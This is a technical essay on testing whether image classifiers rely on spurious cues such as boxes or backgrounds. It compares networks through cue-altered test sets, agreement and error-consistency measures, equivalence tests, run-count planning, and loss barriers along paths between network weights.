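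This problem hardly affects their single-box test, because no answer can match both the box and a conflicting photograph. The image-replaced set also jointly changes the object's shape, its texture and the background. The problem arises when three or more attributes each predict the label and the experimenter randomises them one at a time.

If the experimenter removes attributes instead of randomising them, two redundant attributes are enough to hide the network's reliance on them, because the network can use either one when the other is missing. Tests that suppress only texture or only shape in natural photographs have the same problem.

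Redundant cues therefore require joint changes, but not necessarily 1,023 tests. An experimenter can test each attribute separately, then randomise together all the attributes that seemed not to matter. If each attribute has a limited number of values, some will keep their original value by chance, so a network that still makes no errors is also invariant to changes in any smaller group of these attributes. If errors appear, the experimenter has to test smaller groups to find the attributes responsible. Scimeca and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their networks on all combinations of colour, shape, size and orientation.

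Lubana and colleagues discuss one way combined changes can mislead. If one intervention rotates an object to the left and another rotates it by the same angle to the right, the two cancel, and a network that is sensitive to rotation seems unaffected. They rule this out by requiring each unit intervention to act on a different setting, but one cue can still substitute for another.

### Which changes are on the list

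Mechanistic similarity also depends on the experimenter's list of image changes. Suppose one network recognises birds by shape and another by feather texture. If the list contains only a change of background, both networks are invariant to it and count as similar. If the experimenter adds a change of texture, they count as dissimilar.

If two networks respond differently to a change of background, they remain dissimilar whatever other changes are tested. A finding of similarity holds only for the attributes tested, because testing another could reveal a difference. In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment with faces, the known attributes did not account for the networks' accuracy, so testing only ethnicity, gender and age would have missed something the networks used.

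The experimenter also decides what counts as one attribute. The box in the CIFAR-100 pictures has a colour and a position, which the experimenter can list as one attribute or two. If one network uses only the colour and another uses only the position, they count as different when the two are listed separately, but both count as sensitive to the box when the two are listed as one.

This dependence is useful in practice because the experimenter can choose changes that matter for the intended use, such as a new background for a wildlife camera or a different hospital for an X-ray classifier. Lubana and colleagues recommend choosing changes that reflect weaknesses relevant to the task. Two networks that differ only in their response to an unlikely change then count as the same, which may be what a developer wants.

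### Partial reliance

Invariance is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't show how strongly a network relies on an attribute. Neither of Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifiers was strictly invariant to the background, so both fall into the same category under this definition, although one relied on the background far more than the other. Measured losses are also almost never exactly equal, so an experimenter has to decide how large a difference to treat as zero.

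Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, raise the same objection to pass-or-fail checks of compressed networks. Two compressed copies may both fail a check for ε-equivalence, although the output of one deviates too far from the original on 0.5% of inputs and the output of the other on 10%. They therefore ask for agreement on a minimum share γ of the inputs:

|f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for at least a share γ of all inputs x

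Their share is a fraction of the volume of a region of inputs. A test with cues could apply the same idea to pictures, for example by requiring that randomising the box leave the answer unchanged for at least 95% of the pictures.

Averaging also hides changes that cancel out. If a new background turns 8% of the answers from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although the background affected at least 16% of the pictures. This can only happen if the network makes some errors on the original pictures, as most real classifiers do.

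Loss and accuracy can also disagree. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If that probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the network's answer stays the same. Lubana and colleagues define invariance through the loss but mostly report accuracy, because the loss can grow without limit on altered pictures and is hard to plot. A network can therefore pass the accuracy test they report without meeting their definition of invariance.

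### Counting the predictions that differ

Another way to compare two networks is to count the pictures they label differently. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has a similar motivation, and that others have used such counts to study how networks forget earlier training. They prefer to compare invariances for studying how networks cope with a shift in the data, because predicting the effect of a shift requires a model of how the data arise.

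The shape and background bird classifiers agree on every ordinary picture, so their count of disagreements is zero, yet they will behave very differently when waterbirds appear on land. A high count can also be misleading. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures, but they may have used the same attributes and made different mistakes on difficult pictures.

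However, this supports altering the pictures, but not reducing each network's response to an average. An experimenter can also count how many altered pictures the two networks label differently. Of the two hypothetical networks that use both shape and background, one labels a picture "waterbird" only if both attributes point to it, and the other does so if at least one does. Both are sensitive to both changes, so they are mechanistically similar, and both have 75% accuracy when either attribute is random. But when shape and background conflict, as they do in half of the pictures in each altered set, the first network's label is "landbird" and the second's is "waterbird".

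To introduce their definition, Lubana and colleagues suggest checking whether two models make the same predictions on transformed inputs. That check would distinguish these two networks, but the formal definition does not.

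## Reading the four accuracies

Two of the networks that Lubana and colleagues tested have similar accuracy on one of the four test sets and very different accuracy on the other three. Both are ResNet-18s trained first on CIFAR-10 photographs, 60% of which contained a box, and then on 2,500 photographs without one. In the second stage, one network received ordinary fine-tuning and the other received connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which the researchers designed to break a network's reliance on a cue. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three random seeds.

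| Further training | Cue-removed (NC) | Cue-kept (C) | Cue-randomised (RC) | Image-replaced (RI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

The three accuracies measured with a box present show that the ordinary network relies on the box far more than the CBFT network does. A developer who tested only photographs without a box would see a gap of 1.6 points and might treat the networks as interchangeable. The ordinary network gains 23 points when a matching box appears and loses 52 when the box takes a random position. When another photograph replaces the original, the ordinary network still gives the box's class 83.4% of the time. The CBFT network stays within three points of its cue-removed accuracy whether or not the box matches, and its answer rarely follows the box when the photograph changes.

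The cue-removed score is still useful because it shows that the ordinary network recognises three quarters of the objects when there is no box, even though it mostly follows the box when there is one. Without this score, the network would look as if it had learned nothing about planes and cats.

### Accuracy when the cue and the photograph conflict

The cue-randomised score understates how often the box misleads the ordinary network, because a randomly placed box is sometimes in the right place. Suppose there are K classes and the experimenter draws each box's position uniformly from the K positions used in training. The box then matches the photograph in a share 1/K of the pictures. These are no different from cue-kept pictures, so the network's accuracy on them is C. If a is its accuracy on the remaining pictures, where box and photograph conflict, then

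RC = C/K + (1 − 1/K) × a

and therefore

a = (RC − C/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With K = 10, the ordinary network's accuracy on conflicting pictures is (23.6 − 9.84)/0.9, or about 15%. For the CBFT network, it is (73.4 − 7.15)/0.9, or about 74%. The formula is linear, so it also works for scores averaged over several seeds.

Conflict accuracy can also be compared across datasets with different numbers of classes. A network that always follows the cue has a conflict accuracy of zero regardless of the number of classes, whereas its cue-randomised accuracy is 50% with two classes and 1% with 100.

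The same reasoning applies to the image-replaced set if the replacement photographs come from all ten classes. Let b be the share of conflicting pictures that the network assigns to the box's class. Then RI = C/K + (1 − 1/K) × b. Together, a and b divide the answers to conflicting pictures into three groups. The table includes a third network, which Lubana and colleagues trained from scratch on the 2,500 photographs without boxes.

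| Network | Photograph's class | Box's class | Some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15% | 82% | 3% |
| CBFT | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Never trained with a box | 48% | 6% | 47% |

The ordinary network almost always predicts the class of either the photograph or the box, and it predicts the box's class more than five times as often. The CBFT network's errors on these pictures are mostly ordinary misclassifications.

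The network trained without boxes provides a chance baseline. It misclassifies 52.5% of the conflicting pictures. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 5.8% of its answers would match the box, and the actual figure is 5.5%. Its 9.69% accuracy on the image-replaced set also supports the assumption that the replacement photographs come from all ten classes, in which case the expected accuracy is 10%. If they had always come from a different class than the original, it would have scored about 6%.

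The ideal image-replaced score is 10%, although Lubana and colleagues mark lower scores as better. A network could score far below 10% only by using the box to rule out a class, which is another way of depending on it. The CBFT network shows a slight sign of this. Its accuracy is two points higher when the box conflicts with the photograph than when it matches, and its answers match the conflicting box 1.8% of the time, compared with the 2.9% expected if its errors were spread evenly. Gaps this small could also be due to chance, but Lubana and colleagues did find that leaving out one part of their method produced networks that avoided the class indicated by the cue.

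These formulas are useful for published results that give only the four accuracies. Experimenters who run the test themselves can instead record which pictures conflict, score only those, and count how many answers match the photograph, the cue or neither. The formulas also depend on how the experimenter placed the boxes. If the boxes had never landed in the correct position, the ordinary network's accuracy on conflicting pictures would be the reported 23.6%, still far below the CBFT network's.

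### A control that never saw the cue

A drop in accuracy after adding a cue does not prove that the network had learned to use the cue. Lubana and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on 2,500 clean pictures from the other datasets, then tested them on the same four sets.

| Dataset | Cue-removed | Cue-kept | Cue-randomised | Image-replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, box | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |
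| CIFAR-100, coloured box | 16.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.19 |
| Dominoes, picture of clothing | 48.5 | 31 | 31 | 10.8 |

The boxes make almost no difference to these networks. In Dominoes, however, adding a picture of clothing lowers accuracy from 48.5% to 31%, even though the network never saw clothing during training and so could not have learned which garment goes with which class. Accuracy is equally low whether or not the garment matches the photograph's class. The unfamiliar second picture probably disrupts the network's processing of the photograph.

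Comparing only the cue-removed and cue-randomised sets would show a loss of 17.5 points, which could be mistaken for evidence that the network relied on clothing. Comparing the cue-kept and cue-randomised sets avoids this mistake because both contain the same photographs and the same kinds of cue, and differ only in how the cues are paired with the photographs. If a network has never learned what the cue means, the pairing should not affect its accuracy. The Dominoes control scores 31% on both sets, while the ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 example scores 98.4% on the cue-kept set and 23.6% on the cue-randomised set.

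A control like this is easy to run and measures how much of a drop comes from the change of appearance alone. It is most useful for large or conspicuous cues, such as a second picture or a new background. The Dominoes control was trained on few pictures and recognised fewer than half of the objects, so a stronger network might lose more or less than 17.5 points. For a fair baseline, the control should be about as accurate on clean pictures as the networks being compared.

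Comparing accuracy with kept and randomised cues also helps if every training picture contained a cue, because cue-removed pictures are then unlike the training data.

### Equal accuracies with different answers

Two networks with similar accuracies on all four sets may still give different answers to many of the pictures. For example, if each is right on 75% of the pictures and they never err on the same one, both are right on half of the pictures and only one is right on each of the rest.

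Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed measuring this with error consistency, which compares how often two classifiers err on the same pictures with how often they would do so by chance. The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and the errors are independent, the expected overlap is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

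Error consistency is the observed excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the classifiers err on exactly the same pictures, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than that. For two networks with 75% accuracy, the agreement expected by chance (c_exp) is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. If they never err on the same picture, the observed agreement (c_obs) is 0.5 and κ is −0.33.

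Error consistency is computed only from whether each answer is right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. Suppose a test picture shows a plane with the box cue for cat and the border cue for frog. A network that follows the box answers "cat" and a network that follows the border answers "frog", but they count as agreeing on this picture because both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that distinguishes different wrong answers and also takes the networks' confidence into account. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. A classifier gives each class c a probability, p₁(c) for one network and p₂(c) for the other. The observed agreement is the chance that the two would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

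c_obs = average over pictures of Σ p₁(c) × p₂(c), summed over the classes

For the agreement expected by chance, let q₁ and q₂ be the average probabilities that the networks give to the correct class. Goel and colleagues assume that independent networks spread the rest evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes:

c_exp = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) / (K − 1)

The final step is the same as before, (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp). If only the labels are available, each network's chosen class gets probability 1. The next table uses this simpler version to compare pairs of networks, each with 75% accuracy on pictures from ten classes.

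| Errors of the two networks | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Error consistency | Chance-adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same picture | 50% | 50% | 0% | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| Partly shared, with different wrong labels | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Partly shared, with the same wrong labels | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Always the same | 75% | 0% | 25% | 1 | 1 |

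Accuracy is identical in every row. Error consistency is also the same in the two middle rows, and only the measure that compares the labels distinguishes them.

The full version, which uses probabilities, is useful for close decisions. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Their labels differ although their outputs are nearly equal. In a second pair, one network gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, so they choose the same label with very different confidence. The observed agreement is about 0.50 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, whereas comparing only the labels would count the first pair as complete disagreement and the second as complete agreement.

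However, the same formula gives a network with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 an agreement of only 0.50 with an exact copy of itself. A low value can therefore reflect low-confidence outputs rather than a difference between the networks. Computing each network's agreement with itself as well, or reporting label-based agreement alongside the probability-based version, helps separate the two cases.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) uses the observed agreement for this kind of comparison, because two networks can have similar accuracy but give different answers to individual pictures.

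### Which pictures to compare

Agreement between the two networks is most informative on pictures where the box cue and the photograph conflict. On pictures without a box, the ordinary network and the CBFT network have accuracies of 75.7% and 74.1%, so they must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 75.7 + 74.1 − 100 = 49.8% of them. On conflicting pictures, the ordinary network's answer matches the photograph 15% of the time and matches neither the photograph nor the box 3% of the time, while the CBFT network's answer matches the box 2% of the time. The networks can therefore agree on at most 15 + 3 + 2 = 20% of these pictures.

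High agreement on such pictures is good evidence that two networks respond to the cue the same way, but it doesn't prove that they work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and compare this to two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list. In their experiments, the two networks with the highest error consistency (0.793, on line drawings) had different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

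Moderate agreement is harder to interpret, because networks that use the same attributes can still make different mistakes on difficult pictures. It can be compared with the agreement between networks trained the same way with different seeds. If two networks trained by different methods agree about as often, their disagreements need no explanation beyond the variation between seeds.

Error consistency (κ) also becomes unreliable when accuracies are unequal or very high. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that κ is zero whenever exactly one of the classifiers is perfect. The cue-kept set is close to this case, with the ordinary network scoring 98.4% and the CBFT network 71.5%. Even if the CBFT network made every error the ordinary network made, κ would be only 0.08. That value mostly reflects the accuracy gap, which the experimenter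 already knows.

For two classifiers with equal accuracies, Klein and colleagues interpret κ as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. For example, a κ of 0.47 corresponds to copying 47% of the answers.

Klein and colleagues also show how to calculate a 95% confidence interval for κ, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The experimenter draws pictures at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes κ. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures and accuracies near 75%, no higher than 90%.

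### Sampling error and paired tests

Accuracy is also an estimate, because another set of test pictures would give a slightly different result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes many social science journals for reporting classifier performance without any measure of this uncertainty. For an accuracy p on n independent pictures, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 pictures, the size of the CIFAR-10 test set, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.43 percentage points and a 95% interval of about ±0.85 points. With 1,000 pictures, the interval would be about ±2.7 points.

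An experimenter can compare two networks more precisely when both label the same pictures, because pictures that both get right or both get wrong don't contribute to the gap in accuracy. If exactly one network is right on a share d of the n pictures and the accuracies differ by g, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n). Suppose the two cue-removed scores of 75.7% and 74.1% came from a single pair of networks. The gap would be 1.6 ± 0.6 points if exactly one network were right on 10% of the pictures, and 1.6 ± 1.1 points if exactly one were right on 30%.

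McNemar's test uses the same idea. It counts the pictures that only one network gets right and checks whether they split between the networks more unevenly than coin tosses would. If 1,000 such pictures split 580 to 420, the test statistic is (580 − 420)²/1,000 = 25.6. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

Paired tests require a record of each network's answer to each picture. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, could not run them because it had not linked the individual results across its experimental conditions. Klein and colleagues had to use extra assumptions to estimate intervals for Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, because nobody had stored the networks' individual answers.

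### Showing sameness instead of missing a difference

A significance test does not show whether a difference is large enough to matter, and with few pictures even a large difference can fail to reach significance. Suppose an experimenter tests two networks on 100 pictures. The first network gets 20 right that the second gets wrong, and the second gets 10 right that the first gets wrong. The accuracies differ by ten percentage points, but McNemar's statistic is 100/30 = 3.3, which is not significant. A non-significant result is therefore not enough to show that two networks are the same, because testing on very few pictures makes such a result likely even when they differ.

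Before an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter. Unlike a standard test, which assumes no difference, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. The researcher concludes that the two are equivalent only if the data rule out both possibilities. This procedure, called two one-sided tests, gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error.

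In the illustration with d = 10%, the 90% interval for the gap on cue-removed pictures runs from 1.1 to 2.1 points. The networks are therefore equivalent on this set with a margin of 3 points, even though their accuracies differ significantly, but not with a margin of 1 point. On the image-replaced set, they differ by almost 75 points, far outside any sensible margin. The experimenter should call two networks the same only if they are equivalent on every set, and different if they clearly differ on at least one. If an interval crosses the edge of the margin, that comparison is undecided and needs more data.

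Researchers have to choose the margin, and they can test how much the conclusion depends on it. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 percentage points in advance, then repeated the tests with 3 and 7. The margin should be smaller than any effect researchers want to exclude. *The Deterministic Horizon* used a margin of 5 points, which was also its threshold for counting an effect. The paper acknowledges that a finding of equivalence was therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold. For a test with cues, researchers could decide how large a drop in accuracy on conflicting pictures would be unacceptable in use, and set the margin below it.

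### How many training runs

A large test set is enough to compare two particular networks, such as an old model and its replacement. Comparing two training methods also requires accounting for the random seed, because a second run of the same method produces a different network. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that when one network design was trained with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary photographs, accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. A seed's higher accuracy may not carry over to new pictures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that seeds that did well on one set of test data were no better than average on another.

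An experimenter has to measure the spread in accuracy on each altered set, since it can be much larger there than on ordinary pictures. Among D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, the spread was 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated ones.

The number of runs needed to show equivalence grows with the square of this spread. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a formula for it. If the runs have a standard deviation s and the two methods are in fact equally accurate, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires roughly

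n = 17 × (s/δ)²

runs per method. Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five even when the result is smaller. With a margin of 2 points, a spread of 0.1 points requires only this minimum, while a spread of 2.4 points requires about 25 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number. A larger test set can't replace the extra runs, because it does not make the networks themselves more alike.

Knopov and Shvai checked the formula on a public collection of 1,000 small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.36 points, and a few seeds did much worse than the rest, with the lowest 8 points below the median. For a margin of 1 point, a refined version of the formula gives 33 runs per method. In a related collection, they compared two optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network's parameters) and two activation functions (the functions that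 a network's units apply to their input), using ten pairs of runs with matching seeds for each comparison. In both comparisons, all ten pairs together demonstrated equivalence within 1 point, but subsets of three pairs did so only 3 to 7% of the time.

The CIFAR-10 example averages three seeds, which are usually too few to show that two training methods are equivalent within a narrow margin. Three can be enough to show a large difference, such as the one on the image-replaced set, unless results vary enormously from run to run. The published table doesn't report the spread across the three runs, so it can't support a precise claim about the 1.6-point gap on cue-removed pictures.

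If an experimenter resamples only the test pictures, the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty from training. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations, where runs differed with a standard deviation of 1 point, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Running the same trained model repeatedly doesn't measure that uncertainty either. The three runs in *The Deterministic Horizon* differed only because of random variation on the servers, so they are not equivalent to three separately trained networks.

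Since the spread is unknown beforehand, Knopov and Shvai suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method. A small pilot can easily miss the rare bad seeds and underestimate the spread. When they sized the main experiment directly from the spread in pilots of five, it demonstrated equivalence 60 to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised this to 78 to 80% but required more runs.

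### The procedure

1. Choose the cues to test and the margin within which two accuracies count as equal, before looking at any results.
2. Decide whether the claim concerns two particular networks or two training methods. For training methods, use a pilot to estimate the spread, then train at least five networks per method.
3. Give all networks the same altered pictures and save each answer, with its probabilities, under the picture's number.
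4. Test a control network that never saw the cue, to measure how much the unfamiliar appearance alone lowers accuracy.
5. For each network, compare accuracy on pictures with matching and conflicting cues, and count how many wrong answers follow the cue.
6. Calculate a 90% interval for the difference between the networks, or between the training methods, on each set. Call them equivalent only if every interval lies inside the margin, and different if any interval lies wholly outside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.
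7. Measure agreement on the conflicting pictures and compare it with the agreement between networks that differ only in their seed.

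## Straight paths between weights and shared features

Lubana and colleagues compared networks by their weights as well as by their answers on the four test sets. If two networks have the same design, an experimenter can take any weighted average of their parameters and test the resulting network. If every such average has low loss, a straight low-loss path connects the two networks. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks without such a path must rely on different features. If they are right, an experimenter could detect this difference without knowing which cue to alter.

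### Paths and barriers

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two trained networks. The straight path between them is

γ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its two values. A quadratic path bends towards a third parameter setting, θ₁₂:

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

The straight path needs no training. To find a quadratic path, Lubana and colleagues keep the two ends fixed and train θ₁₂. They pick random values of t, compute the loss at those points on the curve and adjust θ₁₂ to reduce it. The curve depends on the training dataset and may have a high loss on other datasets.

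A path counts as low-loss on a dataset D if the loss never rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

L(γ(t); D) ≤ (1 − t) L(θ₁; D) + t L(θ₂; D) for every t

Any rise above that line is a loss barrier. For two networks with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual measure of its height:

barrier = max over t of L(γ(t)) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂))

An accuracy barrier compares the lowest accuracy on the path with the average accuracy of the two ends. It can disagree with the loss barrier. In the experiments of *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some mixtures had a lower loss than the networks at the ends, and accuracy dropped when the loss rose between these dips. The loss barrier formula understates this rise, so the paper measures it from the dips instead.

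### Reordering the neurons

Two networks can have a barrier between them merely because their hidden units are in a different order. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and η is the function that each hidden unit applies to its input. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, write it,

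W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

P changes the order of the units and Pᵀ rearranges their outgoing weights to match, so the output stays the same.

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network with two ReLU units, incoming weights 1 and −1, and outgoing weights 1 and −1 computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes all four weights zero, so the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

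Training starts from random weights, so every order of the units is equally likely, and the experimenter has to align two networks before interpreting a barrier between them. Finding the best alignment is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known. Lubana and colleagues used activation matching, an approximate method by Ainsworth and colleagues. Layer by layer, it pairs the units whose outputs on the training pictures are most alike. Lubana's team matched units on pictures without boxes. Using pictures with boxes instead made no noticeable difference in a few trials.

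Rescaling ReLU units also preserves the network's function, but Lubana and colleagues don't correct for it because ordinary training rarely produces rescaled copies, whereas it produces all reordered copies equally often.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that reordering neurons is enough to give any two networks found by stochastic gradient descent a straight low-loss path. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that this is very likely for two-layer networks if they are wide enough. For deeper networks, Yunis (2026) notes in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that earlier experiments confirmed the conjecture for wide networks but not for standard ResNets. Without reordering, straight low-loss paths typically require the two networks to share an early part of their training, according to *Mode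 Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026).

### From a network that uses the box to one that does not

In their first path experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained some ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on pictures with a cue and others on pictures without one. They followed four paths between the two kinds of network: a quadratic path trained on pictures with the cue, a quadratic path trained on pictures without it, the straight path, and the straight path after reordering. They measured accuracy on all four test sets at points along each path.

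Both networks do well on pictures that keep the cue, one by using the cue and the other by using the photograph. The researchers found quadratic paths with low loss between them. The straight path had a loss barrier, and reordering the neurons did not remove it. The results were similar for both network designs and all three datasets.

Lubana and colleagues adapt a theorem by Simsek and colleagues to show that a continuous path of zero loss connects any two parameter settings with zero loss, if every layer has at least one unit more than the minimum needed to fit the data. The proof doesn't depend on what the data contain, so it also covers networks that use different features. It doesn't establish how complicated the path must be, but the experiment shows that a single bend can be enough.

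The quadratic paths failed on the altered test sets. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically connected only if a path between them also keeps the loss low on every altered set. No path can do this if a network at either end already has a high loss on one of those sets, so this failure follows from the choice of networks. The more informative finding is that reliance on the box has to change somewhere along the curve, even though the loss on the data used to find the curve stays low. A network can therefore change from one feature to another without visibly changing its performance on ordinary data.

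Later work supports the existence of low-loss curves but questions some of the methods for finding them. Lubana and colleagues used the curve-training method of Garipov and colleagues. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that a bug in the original program for that method had restricted its published tests to networks with similar weights. A second established method gave peak training losses between 0.5 and 1.5 in four runs, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and 0.01 for a trained one. Tian and colleagues instead move the network slightly closer to the target one layer at a time, retraining briefly after each step. For separately trained ResNet-18s, the training loss along their path never exceeded 0.006.

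The barrier on the straight path is harder to interpret, because the two networks had different training data and also came from separate training runs. Separate runs of a standard ResNet can have a barrier between them after reordering even when the data are the same, so the box may not be responsible. Training two networks separately on the same pictures, without boxes, would control for this. On photographs, Lubana and colleagues only compared networks trained with a cue to networks trained without one.

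### Before and after fine-tuning

The second path experiment compares a network with a fine-tuned version of itself, which avoids separate starting points. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on pictures with cues, then fine-tuned them for another 100 passes on pictures without cues. They varied the initial learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, and divided it by ten after 40 passes and again after 80. After reordering, they measured accuracy on all four test sets along the straight path from the original network to the fine-tuned one.

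| Original training pictures with a cue | Learning rate in fine-tuning | Straight path on cue-kept pictures | Response to the altered sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Small or medium | No barrier | Similar before and after |
| Some | Large | Barrier | Network no longer depends on the cue |
| All | Any | Barrier | Different before and after |

When there was no barrier, the fine-tuned network still followed the cue. Its accuracy was high on cue-kept pictures, low on cue-randomised pictures and high on image-replaced pictures, as before fine-tuning. When a large learning rate produced a barrier, accuracy on cue-kept pictures dipped partway along the path. At the fine-tuned end, randomising the cue no longer lowered accuracy, which implies that accuracy on image-replaced pictures was low.

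When every original training picture had a cue, even a small learning rate produced a barrier. These networks had not used the photographs, so they had no useful features for pictures without a cue and had to learn new ones.

A barrier and a change of features therefore appeared together, but the experiment can't show that one implies the other. A large learning rate moves the parameters a long way whatever the network is learning, and Lubana and colleagues compare using one to training from scratch. The experiment didn't include a network that continued training at the same large rate on pictures that still had cues. If a barrier appeared there while the network kept following the cue, that result would contradict the conjecture.

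### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two minimisers of the loss on a dataset are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering units. Equivalently, they conjecture that two networks with the same invariances always have a straight low-loss path between them once their units are in the right order. A single pair with the same invariances and a loss barrier that no such symmetry removes would refute the conjecture.

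The researchers also analyse a simplified network, and their Theorem 1 concerns the opposite direction.

| Statement | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | no straight low-loss path exists | the networks rely on different features |
| Theorem 1 | the networks rely on features of different complexity | no straight low-loss path exists |

The theorem is a restricted form of the conjecture's converse. Where it applies, a straight path between two networks implies that they don't rely on features of different complexity. Lubana and colleagues write that the theorem verifies their claim in the simplified setting, but it doesn't rule out a barrier between two networks that use the same features.

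### The argument for one hidden layer

The simplified network has N hidden ReLU units and computes

f(x) = (1/N) × Σ max(0, wⱼ·x), summed over the units j

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j. All outgoing weights are fixed at 1/N. Lubana and colleagues assume that both networks give exactly the right output for every training example.

The first step of the proof is to show that a straight path of zero loss can exist only if corresponding units are active (output more than zero) on the same examples. Suppose that for some example the input to a unit is 1 in the first network and −1 in the second. The unit then outputs 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. Halfway along the path, its input is 0, so its output is 0 too. A ReLU unit can fall short of the average but never exceed it, so no other unit can make up the difference. The network's output therefore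 drops below the correct value, and the loss rises.

The second step links how often a unit is active to the complexity K of an attribute, which measures how many pieces the boundary between the two labels needs. For K = 0, one straight boundary is enough. For K = 4, the attribute takes values near −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, so it changes four times. Lubana and colleagues argue that a unit in a network that uses an attribute of complexity K is active on a fraction 1/(2K) of inputs. If so, units in networks with different values of K are active at different rates, and no reordering can match them. The formula is undefined at K = 0, but they cite earlier proofs that every unit stays active in that case.

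Finally, they assume simplicity bias, so each network uses only the simplest attribute available to it and a single value of K describes the network. Together, these steps give Theorem 1.

The proof depends heavily on the fixed positive outgoing weights. If two units receive the same input and have outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel, and both can switch off along the path without affecting the output. Positive outgoing weights also limit what the network can compute, because its output halfway between two inputs cannot exceed the average of its outputs for those inputs. To compute the label from the K = 4 attribute alone, a network must output 0 at both −1 and 1, and output 1 at 0, which no network of this form can do. The networks in Lubana and colleagues' experiments did depend on the attribute, which suggests that they differed from the formal model in some way.

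### What the activation patterns add

A corollary comes closer to the direction the conjecture needs. If corresponding units in two networks are active on exactly the same examples, each unit's output changes in a straight line along the path. The mixed network's outputs are then weighted averages of two correct outputs, so they are correct too. So if no straight path exists, the two networks must have different activation patterns under any ordering of their units.

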